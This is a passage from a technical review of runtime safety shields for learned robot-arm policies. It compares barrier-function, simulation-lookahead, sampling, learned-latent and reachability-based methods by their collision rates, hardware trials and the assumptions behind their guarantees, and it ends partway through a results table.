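| AEGIS | 35.74 | 62.55 | 44.90 |
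| Five ellipsoids with tracking | 27.27 | 61.38 | 50.43 |

The new shield collided significantly less often than AEGIS, but its lead in safe success was not statistically significant. It also did better than a version of Morton and Pavone's shield, which collided in 49 per cent of episodes, although that version modelled the arm's shape differently.

The effect of tracking is clearest in the condition where the hazard moved 30 centimetres and stopped. The collision rate fell from 30.3 per cent with a fixed ellipsoid to 22.4 per cent with optical flow. It was 18.4 per cent when the simulator supplied the hazard's true motion and exact shape. Looking for the hazard again at regular intervals did not help, because the program rejected any new position more than five centimetres from the last accepted one, even if it was correct.

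Average rates can hide a repeated error. In six of the 624 episodes in this condition, the vision-language model gave the same plausible but wrong name, so the shield protected a different object. Better tracking or a better barrier would not have protected the real hazard.

Agarwal and Raghunathan state that their guarantee requires the theorem's usual premises and a stationary hazard with an exactly known shape and position. The actual system estimates the hazard's shape, holds each command between updates and leaves the hazard's velocity out of the barrier condition. If the optimization problem has no solution, the arm executes the policy's nominal command and the system logs it. They therefore treat the reduction in collisions as an experimental result.

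They also tested the shield on an SO-101, a small, inexpensive arm, in four placement tasks with four episodes of each. A bottle or box obstructed the arm's path, and a person moved it by hand. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the shield on and in 11 of 16 with it off. If the episodes were independent and the shield had no effect, a difference this large would occur about once in 90 such experiments. The shielded arm's contact rate is much less certain, because 3 contacts in 16 episodes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 4 to 46 per cent. The arm completed 11 placements with the shield and 13 without it, too small a difference to show that the shield affected completion.

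### Telling the target from the obstacles

A shield that kept the gripper away from every object would prevent grasping. AEGIS therefore protects one named object, whereas *Your Model Already Knows* treats every object as an obstacle except the one the policy is reaching for.

The shield uses the policy's own calculations to identify which object it should not treat as an obstacle. A network like π0.5 contains many *attention heads*, components that give some parts of the image more weight than others. In four trial episodes, one head gave most weight to the object the policy was currently handling. The shield scores each object by adding up this head's weights over recent images and adjusting for the object's size in the image. It then exempts the object with the highest score. If no object scores clearly higher than the others, all of them remain obstacles. A separate program tracks every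 object at each step.

The tests add a third level to SafeLIBERO, in which an obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds during the episode and then stops. The comparison shield received the obstacle's true position at the start but never updated it. Averaged over the four suites, the collision rates were:

| | Still obstacles (%) | Moving obstacles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 82.3 | 76.3 |
| Fixed ellipsoid at the true starting position | 20.8 | 70.8 |
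| Attention-guided shield | 27.4 | 26.9 |

The attention-guided shield tracked moving obstacles and the other shield did not, so its large gain with them does not show that the attention signal works well. Still obstacles are a better test of the signal. With these, the attention-guided shield did somewhat worse overall, and much worse on long tasks with an obstacle in the arm's path, where it collided in 39.5 per cent of episodes compared with 14 per cent for the other shield. The comparison was demanding, however, because the other shield was given the true starting position, which no real system would have.

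The attention-guided shield covers only the gripper, and its designers call its barrier a practical safety margin without a formal certificate. Unlike Agarwal and Raghunathan's shield, it makes an emergency stop when it finds no safe command. On a workstation with two graphics processors, it uses 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per step, which leaves almost no room for a slower computer or a more thorough detector.

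### Simulating each command before the arm moves

A barrier limits how fast the arm may approach an object, regardless of what would happen on contact. A shield can instead predict the consequences of a command and reject it if they are bad. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, measured how well this could work with perfect prediction by letting the shield run an exact copy of the simulator.

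The policy's output is partly random, so different random seeds give different chunks of actions. The shield first simulates the half-second chunk that the policy would have executed. If that chunk breaks a safety rule, the shield simulates 15 alternatives and picks the one with the fewest violations. If every candidate is unsafe, it also tries lifting the gripper straight up, or up and away from the nearest object. An episode counts as unsafe if the arm moves a bystander object by more than five millimetres, produces a contact force above 200 newtons, collides with itself or tilts a carried object too far.

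On a set of ten longer LIBERO tasks, the shield raised the share of safe episodes with π0.5 from 70.5 to 94.0 per cent, while task success fell from 88 to 83 per cent. Across three policies and several versions of LIBERO, the share of safe episodes rose by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points. Sampling more alternatives has limited value, because in more than 40 per cent of the cases where the policy's first choice was unsafe, none of 64 candidates was safe. π0.5 kept most of its gain when the shield compared the policy's chunk only with the two lifting motions. This supports the idea behind model predictive shielding, where the arm always has a simple manoeuvre ready.

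Nobody has an exact simulator of a real kitchen, so Bolla also trained networks to predict which chunks would be unsafe. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the networks scored up to 0.86 at recognising dangerous situations, but only 0.55 to 0.56 at ranking the candidate chunks within one situation. A network that received no information about the candidates recognised danger as well as the best of the others. A high score for detecting danger is therefore no evidence that a network can choose a safe action.

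The simulated lookahead is also sensitive to small position errors. A median error of 3.2 millimetres removed 70 per cent of the gain on one set of tasks and 34 per cent on another. Barriers tolerate much larger errors. When Agarwal and Raghunathan shifted the hazard's ellipsoid by 25 millimetres, their shield kept 92 per cent of its benefit. A barrier around an oversized ellipsoid leaves a gap that can absorb such errors, whereas the lookahead lets the arm pass at any distance short of contact. The lookahead is also too slow for a robot that needs a decision every quarter of a second, because the calculation took five to eight seconds when the first chunk was unsafe.

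### When the shield moves the arm into unfamiliar positions

When Agarwal and Raghunathan's five-ellipsoid shield was used with stationary obstacles, the arm avoided the obstacle but failed its task in 21.9 per cent of episodes, up from 1.5 per cent without a shield. Some of these episodes would have ended in a collision without the shield, so the arm would not otherwise have completed the task in all of them.

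Part of the problem is distribution shift. Hu and colleagues observed that AEGIS could push the gripper higher than it usually was in the policy's training data. The policy then behaved erratically and did not return to the task. The barrier conditions can hold throughout such an episode.

Agarwal and Raghunathan point out that action chunks add a delay, because the policy cannot respond to the shield's corrections within the current chunk. Suppose a chunk contains ten small movements and the shield removes nine millimetres from the first. If the other nine go through unchanged, the arm stays nine millimetres from its planned position until the policy receives the next image. VLPSA reduces this error by treating the chunk as a path to follow, so the arm moves back towards the path once the obstacle permits.

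A more direct remedy is to change the training data. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) proposes collecting more varied demonstrations, so that the policy is trained on positions like those the shield might move the arm to. The shield stays in place, and the aim is to make the policy work better with it.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, instead train a policy so that it can later do without the shield. Their policy learns by trial and error, with a shield correcting its commands during training. It also loses reward when a command breaks the barrier condition or needs a large correction. The reward matters because a shield alone makes unsafe commands harmless, and the policy then has no reason to stop issuing them. In their main comparison, a simulated point robot had to reach a goal among obstacles in 1,000 random layouts:

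| Training method | Success with the shield on (%) | Success with the shield off (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No shield or safety reward | – | 51.4 |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9 |
| Shield only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Shield and safety reward | 99.0 | 92.7 |

When tested without a shield, the policy trained with only a shield did worse than a policy that had never had one. Guerrier and colleagues' wheeled robot similarly drove through the obstacle once its filter was off. In tests without the shield, nearly all the improvement came from the safety reward, and training with the shield as well added less than one percentage point. Training with the shield helped more when random disturbances pushed the robot during training and testing. Success without a runtime shield was then 91.7 per cent after training with both the shield and the safety reward, and 87.6 per cent after training with the reward alone.

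Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot this way, and it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a runtime shield. They did not test an arm. Even in the simple navigation task, switching off the shield raised the failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent, and the invariance proof no longer applied. Near people, the training method is therefore more useful for reducing how often the shield must act than for replacing it.

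### Obstacles that are people

The obstacles in SafeLIBERO are household objects, and even the moving ones are slow. Agarwal and Raghunathan's hazard moves just over one centimetre in the quarter of a second between tracking updates, while a person walking at 1.6 metres per second moves 40 centimetres. When Agarwal and Raghunathan moved a hazard five centimetres from its ellipsoid, the shield lost nearly three quarters of its benefit. A walking person covers that distance in about 0.03 seconds, less than one step of the 20 Hz control loop.

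A milk carton also keeps its shape and does not react to the robot, whereas a person can bend, open a hand or reach for the same cup as the gripper. Optical flow tracking that keeps an ellipsoid's original size and height would miss much of this movement. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) includes tasks with a simulated human hand in the workspace, which test whether a policy can plan around the shape of a hand. The hand stays still in some of these tasks, so they cannot test what happens when someone pulls back in surprise or reaches in to help.

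VLPSA, at least, was tested with a real person, in one continuous run on a Franka FR3 arm. The person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace while the arm completed two pick-and-place tasks, and the barrier value stayed positive. This shows that the system can react to a person, but a single run cannot establish how often it would fail to do so.

When a person hands a robot a cup, the gripper has to touch the cup while avoiding fingers only a centimetre or two away. The benchmarks with separate targets and obstacles don't test this. The ellipsoid that AEGIS places around the gripper extends 6 to 12 centimetres from its centre, so it would overlap the fingers before the gripper could close on the cup. The shield would have to either block the handover or stop protecting the person's hand.

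Counting displaced objects is also a poor way to measure injury. SafeLIBERO records a collision when the arm nudges a carton by two millimetres, but it might record nothing if the arm pressed a person's hand flat against the table, because the hand could not move.

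## Tests on real arms without people in reach

A real arm adds errors that a simulator can leave out. Commands take effect after a delay, friction can hold a joint still when the commanded speed is very small, and a camera may place an object several millimetres from its true position. The joints also need time to reach the speed the shield commands, and because of this lag a tool can cross a barrier even if the motors are strong enough and the shield runs continuously.

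Suppose the arm closes about 63 per cent of the gap between its actual and commanded speed in T seconds, a common model of a motor with a speed controller. If the tool is at distance d from a flat wall and the shield caps its commanded approach speed at γd, the distance obeys

T d̈ + ḋ + γd = 0

A tool that starts slowing when it reaches the cap never crosses the wall if the gain γ is at most 1/(4T). For a T of 50 milliseconds, that limit is 5 per second. With a gain of 10 per second, a tool moving at 0.5 metres per second starts slowing 5 centimetres from the wall, overshoots it by about 3 millimetres and then returns. A one-centimetre margin would cover this overshoot, but confirming that requires measuring T on the actual arm.

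### Shields tested only on simulated arms

Some of the shields closest to the workspace cylinder have yet to face these errors. Morton and Pavone call their program OSCBF, for operational space control barrier function. It combines five kinds of limit, and they timed each kind alone and all of them together on a simulated Franka arm:

| Limit | Conditions | Cycles per second, speed control | Cycles per second, torque control with full dynamics |
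|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid singularities | 1 | 10,730 | 2,950 |
| Keep the tool point in a box | 6 | 22,490 | 3,540 |
| Joint limits | 14 | 13,410 | 3,360 |
| Avoid collisions with the whole arm | 21 | 5,920 | 2,600 |
| Keep the whole arm in a box | 126 | 4,960 | 2,240 |
| All of these | 168 | 3,210 | 1,890 |

The singularity barrier is h = μ(q) − ε, where μ is the product of the singular values of the tool's Jacobian. These values measure how far the tool moves in different directions for a unit of joint motion. μ is zero at a singularity, so the barrier stops the arm just before it reaches one.

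To protect the task, the program minimises

‖W_j N(q̇ − q̇_nominal)‖² + ‖W_o J(q̇ − q̇_nominal)‖²

These are the two penalties described earlier. One is on joint motion that leaves the tool still, which N picks out, and the other is on changes in the tool's motion. The designer sets the weights W_j and W_o. Under torque control, the program measures changes in acceleration rather than changes in torque, because the same extra torque accelerates a light wrist much more than a heavy shoulder.

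An operator steered the simulated tool to push all 168 barriers towards zero, and none became negative. In a separate test with limited motor torque, the nominal controller commanded the tool to move rapidly out of the permitted region. The tool stayed inside under both speed and torque control. Under speed control it strayed from its straight path because the motors could not reach the speeds that the shield allowed.

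Morton and Pavone leave hardware tests to future work. They report average timings, but a motor loop running at 1,000 cycles per second needs every result within a millisecond. They also report minimum rates for cluttered scenes, but 5 per cent of cycles can be slower than these, or 50 per second in such a loop.

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe a simpler design, closer to the plain clamp, in *LabGuard*. The system translates written laboratory rules, such as which chemicals must not mix, into checks that run before each robot action. It also has a geometric filter with three fixed limits: the tool point must stay in a box, each joint must keep a margin from the ends of its range, and no joint may exceed 80 per cent of its top speed. They state that the filter does not solve a quadratic program and that they do not claim the guarantee of a CBF controller.

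A guarantee would be hard to give, partly because the speed limit does not drop as a joint nears the end of its range. The margin therefore has to cover the whole stopping distance. A joint with a top speed of 2 radians per second could reach the margin at 1.6 radians per second. If it brakes at 10 radians per second squared, the margin must be at least 0.13 radians, or about 7 degrees. The box also does not protect the elbow.

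In a simulated pouring task designed to provoke errors, the geometric filter alone reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.9 per episode and raised successes from 3 to 9 in 30 episodes. A separate checker scored these runs, but in the ordinary tasks LabGuard logged the violations itself, so it could not record a hazard for which it had no rule. In another test, the system missed 16 of 70 scripted hazards even with perfectly translated rules, because it had no suitable check for them.

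*A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) puts the barrier in the program that converts a desired tool pose into joint angles. The desired pose blends a human operator's command with an automatic assistant's. Blending needs its own safeguard because if the operator steers left around a post and the assistant steers right, the average goes through the post.

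BarrierIK merges the conditions for all obstacles into one with a smooth approximation of the maximum:

(1/K) log Σ exp(K c_i)

Here c_i is the amount by which obstacle i's condition falls short, and K sets how closely the formula approximates the largest c_i. The result is never below that maximum, so keeping it at or below zero satisfies every condition. With n obstacles, this makes the constraint at most log(n)/K stricter than necessary.

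With the barrier, the simulated arm still averaged 16.8 collisions per run on a path through a narrow frame, compared with 19.3 for a method that only penalised closeness to obstacles and 44.1 with no avoidance. With slowly moving obstacles, the arm averaged 2.05 collisions using the barrier and 1.55 using the penalty. Contacts were shorter and shallower with the barrier. Guler and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to position updates in discrete steps and to a solver that uses linear approximations of the constraints. The barrier condition also omits the obstacles' velocities.

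Ten people then controlled the arm in virtual reality at 90 updates per second, picking up three cubes among obstacles. Each completed five trials with each of six controllers, for 300 trials in total. With most controllers, about 80 per cent of trials succeeded. Participants tended to prefer either no assistance or assistance combined with the barrier, but none of the differences in their workload ratings was statistically significant. Because the participants were operators outside the scene, the study measured how the arm feels to control with the shield but could not test whether the shield protects someone beside the arm.

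### Turning rules about objects into shapes

A collision barrier allows a robot arm to carry a cup of water above a laptop, because the cup touches nothing. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a shield that forbids such motions and tested it on a real Franka FR3 arm. A camera first records 50 to 200 images with depth, and software combines them into a map of labelled objects. A language model, GPT-4o, then answers questions about each object, such as whether a cup of water may pass above it.

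Each forbidden relation becomes a shape. In the simplest case this is an ellipsoid, with

h = (x/a)² + (y/b)² + (z/c)² − 1

where x, y and z give the tool's position relative to the ellipsoid's centre. Other exponents make the shape more like a box. To forbid the space above a laptop, the program copies the laptop's measured points, moves the copies above the robot's workspace and fits a shape around both sets. The result is a column that the tool point must not enter. The column has to be wide enough to allow for the size of the cup, because the barrier applies to the tool point.

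The language model also determines where the arm should be cautious, which changes how fast h may fall. In one demonstration, the ordinary condition was ḣ ≥ −h² and the cautious one ḣ ≥ −h²/4. At the fastest permitted approach, 1/h = 1/h(0) + t in the first case and 1/h(0) + t/4 in the second, so h takes at least 9 seconds to fall from 1 to 0.1 normally and at least 36 seconds with caution. A linear barrier with a gain of 1 would allow the same drop in 2.3 seconds.

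Operators steered the arm through eight combinations of scene and held object, five times each, while the shield ran at 45 updates per second. The arm never violated a constraint in these 40 trajectories. With a shield that enforced only collision avoidance and joint limits, an arm carrying a cup of water past a pile of books spent 65 per cent of the time in violation. That comparison mainly confirms that a shield enforces only the constraints built into it. Violations were measured against the fitted shapes, so the count would not have revealed a badly fitted column.

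The rule about tilting is weaker than the others because Brunke and colleagues penalise rotation in the objective instead of forbidding it. They did this to make the optimisation program more likely to have a solution. The median rotation speed was 75 per cent lower with a cup of water than with a dry sponge, but the invariance proof does not cover the cup's angle.

The list of rules can also be wrong. On a test set of just over 50 constraints, the language model found 99 per cent of the necessary ones, but only 60 per cent of those it proposed were necessary. Unnecessary rules reduce the arm's working space, and any missing rule leaves a hazard uncovered. The researchers adjusted the prompt until the model did well on their validation data, so it could do worse on new objects. Even if the model had missed nothing, a test set of this size could not rule out a true miss rate of 6 per cent.

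The same shield corrected learned policies in a real kitchen, where it kept a metal cup out of a microwave and a spray can off a stove. The tests covered five such scenarios, with five trials each. All the scenes were static apart from the object in the gripper. If someone moved the laptop after the camera recorded the scene, the forbidden column would stay where the laptop had been.

### Checking joint positions by sampling

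Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, avoid writing a barrier function. Their shield asks a simulator whether the arm would collide at particular joint angles, and uses the answers to build a safe region around the arm's present posture:

1. It takes the box of all joint positions that the arm could reach in one step, at most 0.03 radians per joint for the learned policy on the real arm.
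2. It draws 1,024 random positions from the box, adds others near the present and commanded positions, and checks each one for collisions.
3. If too many collide, it searches back from those positions towards the arm's present posture until it finds free ones, and cuts the box with flat planes there.
4. It repeats this up to 12 times, until few enough of the sampled positions collide.
5. It shortens the policy's command to fit the remaining region.

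Step 5 scales commands down, whereas a CBF-QP makes the smallest correction that keeps them safe. If the safe region extends only 40 per cent as far as the original box in the commanded direction, the shield multiplies every command in that direction by 0.4, including short commands that were already safe. The joint motion slows down but keeps its direction, while a CBF-QP would let the arm slide past the obstacle.

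If the 12 rounds are not enough, the arm moves away from obstacles towards the region's Chebyshev centre, the centre of the largest ball that fits inside it. In 200 simulated episodes with a Franka arm, the policy succeeded 66 per cent of the time with this fallback and 44 per cent when the arm stopped instead, because a stopped arm got stuck beside obstacles.

The method guarantees with 99.5 per cent confidence that at most 2 per cent of the region's volume is in collision. As Beaudin and colleagues acknowledge, this gives little information about how likely a particular command is to cause a collision unless the policy chooses evenly from the whole region. A policy reaching for an object beside an obstacle might repeatedly choose from the part that is in collision. The extra samples in step 2 reduce this risk, but the guarantee still assumes that the policy chooses evenly.

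The guarantee also weakens with repetition. If commands really were spread evenly, 2 per cent of 1,000 steps would still allow 20 steps in collision. The simulated arm did far better, with collisions in 0.02 per cent of steps according to the text and 0.04 per cent according to the results table. There is also a gap in the calculation. The required number of samples is

2 ln(1/δ) / (ετ²)

The formula gives about 2,100 with the published settings (δ = 0.005, ε = 0.02 and τ = 0.5). This is roughly twice the number used, so the stated confidence does not follow from the formula.

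On a real xArm7, a learned policy had to move objects into a bin with a cylindrical obstacle in its usual path. Each condition had 25 runs:

| | Runs with a collision | Successful runs | Average time when successful (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | – | 16 | 49 |
| Obstacle, no shield | 25 | 13 | 54 |
| Obstacle, with shield | 0 | 11 | 97 |

Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference between 25 collisions and none, but it could easily explain the difference between 13 and 11 successes. The remaining failures with the shield came from a loop in which the fallback pushed the arm away from the obstacle and the policy pushed it back. There were also no collisions in 20 further runs in which a camera estimated the obstacle's position and the shield enlarged its model of the obstacle by 2 millimetres to cover the calibration error.

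The real arm also needed a safety margin of 0.005 radians at the region's edge. When a command came within this margin, the shield switched to the fallback even though the region had passed its test. The tests therefore support the method with the margin included.

### Learning a barrier from images of spills

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, train a barrier for a real Franka arm that lifts an open bag of sweets, using human judgements of whether an image shows a spill. The bag is hard to describe with ellipsoids, and whether it spills depends on how it folds and where the gripper holds it, but a person can easily see from an image that it has spilled.

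One network compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how commands will change it. A second network, trained on images labelled as safe or failed, gives each state s a margin ℓ(s), which is negative after a spill. The barrier is a value V defined by

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max V(next state) }

where the maximum is over all commands. V is the smallest margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from now on. The shield accepts a command if the value afterwards is at least α times the present value. With α = 0.85, the robot may lose at most 15 per cent of its remaining margin in one step.

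A network trained only to separate safe images from failures gives a margin that jumps at the moment of the spill. Until then, nearly all commands look equally safe, so the shield cannot detect which ones lead towards a spill. Nakamura and colleagues penalise steep changes during training to make the margin smoother. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the steepness of the barrier V has an upper limit proportional to the steepness of the margin ℓ. A smooth margin is therefore enough for a smooth barrier under those assumptions, but the theorem does not show that a steep margin must produce a steep barrier.

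A second problem was V's training data, which came from cautious behaviour and included few actions that lift a bag. Adding examples from the task policy improved V's estimates. Without them, the shielded arm spilled the sweets in 20 per cent of trials when it followed a fixed, unsafe lifting motion.

In operation, the shield scores up to 7,600 candidate commands in about 10 milliseconds and picks the acceptable one most like the policy's. If it finds none, a learned safety policy takes over. The main test used a policy that the researchers had deliberately trained on both safe and unsafe demonstrations, with 20 trials from each of three starts:

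| How often the policy spills without a shield | Success without a shield (%) | Success with a switching shield (%) | Success with the latent barrier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Never | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| In 85% of trials | 15 | 5 | 40 |

Neither shield allowed a spill. The switching shield, which hands over to the safety policy whenever a command looks unsafe, mostly kept the bag on the table. The latent barrier steered the arm to a better grasp, but it still stalled in 60 per cent of trials from the third start, partly because it sometimes moved the arm into positions unfamiliar to the policy.

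### Written shapes and learned barriers

A written barrier can express any constraint a designer can put into a formula, such as a limit on distance, joint angle, speed or tilt. The invariance proof applies as long as the model and the map are correct.

A learned barrier can represent any failure that people can recognise in its training images. It has no comparable proof, because the compressed state, the predicted motion and the value V are all approximations. A proof would need a limit on their combined error for every image the cameras might produce. Nakamura and colleagues say that their method has no formal guarantee. Their trials varied the starting positions of the arm and the bag, so they do not show how the barrier would perform with a different kind of bag.

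The semantic shield lies between the two, because a learned system chooses the rules and labels the objects, and ordinary barriers enforce the resulting shapes. The proof covers only the enforcement, so it shows that the cup stays out of the column above the laptop provided the system has recognised the laptop. Its advantage over a latent barrier is that a person can inspect the rules and shapes before the arm moves.

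A designer could combine a workspace cylinder with a learned barrier against spills. If the two conflict, the program should relax the learned condition and keep the cylinder condition. The proof for the cylinder then still applies even if the learned barrier is wrong.

### How many clean runs are enough

None of the three shields tested on real arms failed in its main hardware trials, but there were few trials. By the earlier rule, n trials without a failure put the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n. The table gives the exact bounds:

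| Test | Control rate | Trials without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate (%) | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brunke and colleagues, steered by hand | 45 per second | 40 | 7.2 | None described |
| Beaudin and colleagues, known obstacle | Not reported | 25 | 11.3 | Move to centre of safe region |
| Beaudin and colleagues, camera estimate | Not reported | 20 | 13.9 | Move to centre of safe region |
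| Nakamura and colleagues | About 10 ms per shield calculation | 60 | 4.9 | Learned safety policy |

Even these bounds are optimistic, because many of the trials share a scene or a starting position. In 20 of the 60 bag trials, the policy would not have spilled anything even without a shield. The other 40, where the shield was needed, give a bound of 7.2 per cent.

Small tests can find common failures but not rare ones. Sixteen episodes with the SO-101 arm were enough to produce three contacts. Bringing the upper bound on the failure rate below one in a thousand would take 3,000 runs without a failure. At 97 seconds per run, Beaudin and colleagues would need about 80 hours of arm movement, plus the time to reset the scene after every run.

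Testing only difficult situations makes better use of those hours. An obstacle in the policy's usual path tests the shield in every run, so 25 runs with one provide more evidence about the shield than 25 runs on an empty table. If such an obstacle were present in one ordinary run in 20, and the shield caused no collisions in the rest, the bound of 11.3 per cent would become about 0.6 per cent of all runs. To use that figure, somebody would first have to measure how often obstacles get in the way where the arm works.

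## Tests with people in the robot's workspace

Researchers cannot let an unshielded arm hit volunteers to measure how much a shield helps, so they usually replay recordings of people's movements to a simulated robot or have people work beside an arm whose shield is already on. To measure contact force, they put an instrument where a hand would be. Recorded people cannot react to the robot, and tests with live people have so far involved few participants.

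### Stopping before a person can arrive

A keep-out barrier relies on an estimate of the person's velocity, which can change within a fraction of a second. Reachability analysis needs only an upper limit on a person's speed, because it computes every position that the robot or a person could occupy within a given time. In *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, Pereira, Baumann and colleagues used reachability analysis to slow or stop an arm on its planned path. In 2022, Thumm and Althoff built the same idea into a shield for learned policies in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*. The *SARA shield* (Safe Autonomous human-robot collaboration through Reachability Analysis) is based on their design.

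At every control cycle, the shield goes through these steps:

1. It plans a short motion in which the arm follows the policy's command for one more cycle and then brakes to a stop on the same path.
2. It encloses everything each link would sweep through during that motion in a capsule.
3. It encloses the person's body parts in capsules as well, and enlarges them by the farthest the person could move before the arm stops.
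4. If no robot capsule touches a human capsule, the arm carries out the next cycle of the command.
5. If any of them touch, the arm brakes with the manoeuvre that passed the check one cycle earlier.

The guarantee follows by induction, because the arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and never continues moving without a verified way to stop. This is model predictive shielding, described earlier, but with all possible human movements instead of a single prediction.

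The proof fails if the capsules are too small. In step 2, the program approximates the path of each end of a link by a straight line, then widens the capsule to cover the actual curved path. If a point's acceleration never exceeds a, it strays from the line by at most aT²/8 in a time T. With an acceleration limit of 5 metres per second squared and a time of 0.2 seconds, that is 2.5 centimetres.

For step 3, Pereira and colleagues assumed that no part of the body moves faster than 2 metres per second. Their arm needed at most 174 milliseconds to stop, and sensing and computing added 12 milliseconds, so the capsules around the person grew by up to 37 centimetres. Every further 100 milliseconds of camera delay would add 20 centimetres. A slower arm stops sooner, so the capsules grow less. As someone approaches, the check alternately fails and passes, and the arm settles at a reduced speed instead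 of stopping.

The guarantee covers only people who stay below the speed limit and whom the sensors have located to within a known error. It ensures only that the arm is at rest when contact occurs.

### A policy that learns beside a recorded person

Thumm and Althoff tested their shield on a simulated six-joint arm that learned by trial and error. The policy chose a new joint target every 200 milliseconds, and the shield checked the motion every 4 milliseconds, so the arm could brake long before the policy chose its next target. The simulated person's movements came from a public motion-capture recording of someone walking to a table and using a wrench. In each episode, the simulator shifted the person's position by up to 20 centimetres and the start time by up to a second.

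In a test with random goals, the unshielded policy hit the person in about 20 per cent of episodes. With the shield, the arm never hit the person while moving. Both policies reached their goals in about 65 per cent of episodes. About 10 per cent of the shielded episodes ended when the recorded person walked into the stationary arm, and the remaining 25 per cent ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the goal.

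In a harder test, the person stood on the shortest route to the goal. The unshielded policy collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of episodes later, and it never learned to reach the goal. The shielded policy learned to go around the person. A collision ended the episode, so the shield gave the policy more chances to find a route that worked.

One recording includes only a few of the things people do around robots, so these results are weak evidence of how often the shield would fail with other movements. The argument that it would work with those movements depends on the proof and its assumptions.

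### Allowing contact at low energy

A robot that must stop before every possible contact cannot take an object from someone's hand. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* therefore extends the shield to power and force limiting, in which the arm may touch a person if the contact is gentle enough. The program performs the same overlap check, but the arm may continue despite an overlap if the kinetic energy behind the link is below a limit for the body part involved.

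For link i, the program calculates this energy as

T_i = ½ q̇_iᵀ B(q) q̇_i

Here B(q) is the arm's inertia matrix, and q̇_i contains the joint speeds, with the speeds of joints beyond link i set to zero because those joints do not move it.

The energy the shield allows depends on whether the person can move away. The limit is 0.375 joules when an edge-shaped tool strikes a hand that is free to move, but only 0.02 joules when the tool could trap the hand against a table. Because energy grows with the square of speed, the same arm may move about 4.3 times as fast when trapping is impossible.

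The program rules out trapping between a link and a surface if at least one of these statements holds throughout the motion:

- The body part cannot reach the surface.
- The gap between the link and the surface stays wider than the body part.
- Every point on the link that could trap the body part is moving away from the surface.

The program has to check more than the point of the link nearest the surface, because a turning link can lift at one end while the other end closes on a hand. It applies similar tests to pairs of robot links. If several body parts could be trapped together, such as one hand lying on the other, it adds their thicknesses.

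To measure how much these rules slow the robot, the researchers recorded six people with motion capture while the arm stood still. Each person stacked blocks, built a tower, solved a puzzle, drove screws and assembled robot modules, for three minutes per task. The researchers then replayed the 30 recordings to a simulated arm that moved back and forth across the table. They compared the share of its path that the arm completed under different safety methods, with the unshielded arm as 100 per cent:

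| Method | Path completed with a blunt tool (%) |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8 |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5 |
| Stop before a person can arrive, using reachability | 59.2 |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5 |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3 |
| Limit speed by the arm's effective mass, assuming a stationary person | 83.4 |
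| SARA shield | 92.6 |

People might move differently beside a moving arm, so the researchers ran the shield on a real Schunk arm while a user performed the same tasks next to it. The arm completed 93.7 per cent of its path with the SARA shield and 55.9 per cent with the version that must stop before contact. Both figures are close to the simulated ones, which suggests the recordings were realistic enough for measuring speed.

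### Measuring contacts without a person

The contact-force tests used a commercial device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. The researchers took five measurements for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts, and none of the 100 exceeded its limit. They entered the position of the simulated body part by hand, so the tests show that the arm slows enough when the shield has the right position, but they don't account for errors in tracking a real person. The shield limits only the initial impact, so a separate force sensor and reaction program had to relieve the pressure afterwards.

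To test contacts in which the person can move away, the researchers had the arm strike a pendulum and calculated the pendulum's energy from the height of its swing. This energy always stayed below the shield's limit. By conservation of energy, the pendulum cannot receive more energy than the robot had, so the robot's energy at contact may have exceeded the pendulum's, although the researchers argue that it cannot have. If the two masses are equal and the impact is completely inelastic, the pendulum swings with only a quarter of the robot's energy. The researchers suspect that their impacts were not fully elastic, since the measured energies at higher speeds were well below the limit. The test therefore shows how much energy moved the pendulum, but gives weaker evidence about how much a person's skin would absorb.

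The method also assumes that nobody moves into a harmful contact, so it treats the robot's own speed as the highest possible impact speed. A hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms moving at 1.6 metres per second carries 0.77 joules of kinetic energy. The shield's limit for a blunt contact with the hand is 0.49 joules, so a person could exceed it by striking a stationary robot arm.

### Keeping a learned policy on its path

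If a shield pushes the arm aside, it can cause distribution shift for a policy trained on demonstrations. Braking has the advantage of keeping the arm on the policy's planned path. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a method called path-consistent safety filtering (PACS). It is designed for diffusion policies, which generate a chunk of actions by starting with random numbers and gradually removing noise.

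PACS turns a chunk into a list of joint positions and computes the fastest smooth motion through all of them within the arm's limits. The reachability check from the SARA shield runs on this motion up to 1,000 times per second and, if necessary, brakes the arm along the same path. Because the policy receives camera images and joint angles but no joint speeds, slowing the arm does not in itself give the policy unfamiliar inputs.

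Planning through the whole chunk of actions matters because the earlier shield accepted only one target at a time and planned to stop at each one. In simulation, treating each action separately this way reduced average task success from 69 to 41 per cent.

Römer and colleagues tested PACS on a Franka FR3 arm in three tasks. The arm sorted red blocks while a person removed green ones from the same table, took blocks from a person's moving hand, and put a fork with food into a mouth. For the measured feeding runs, the mouth was a hole in a printed face, and tests with a real person were only a demonstration. Each row below comes from 30 runs per condition:

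| Task and policy | Success without PACS (%) | Success with PACS (%) | Time in an unsafe state without PACS (%) |
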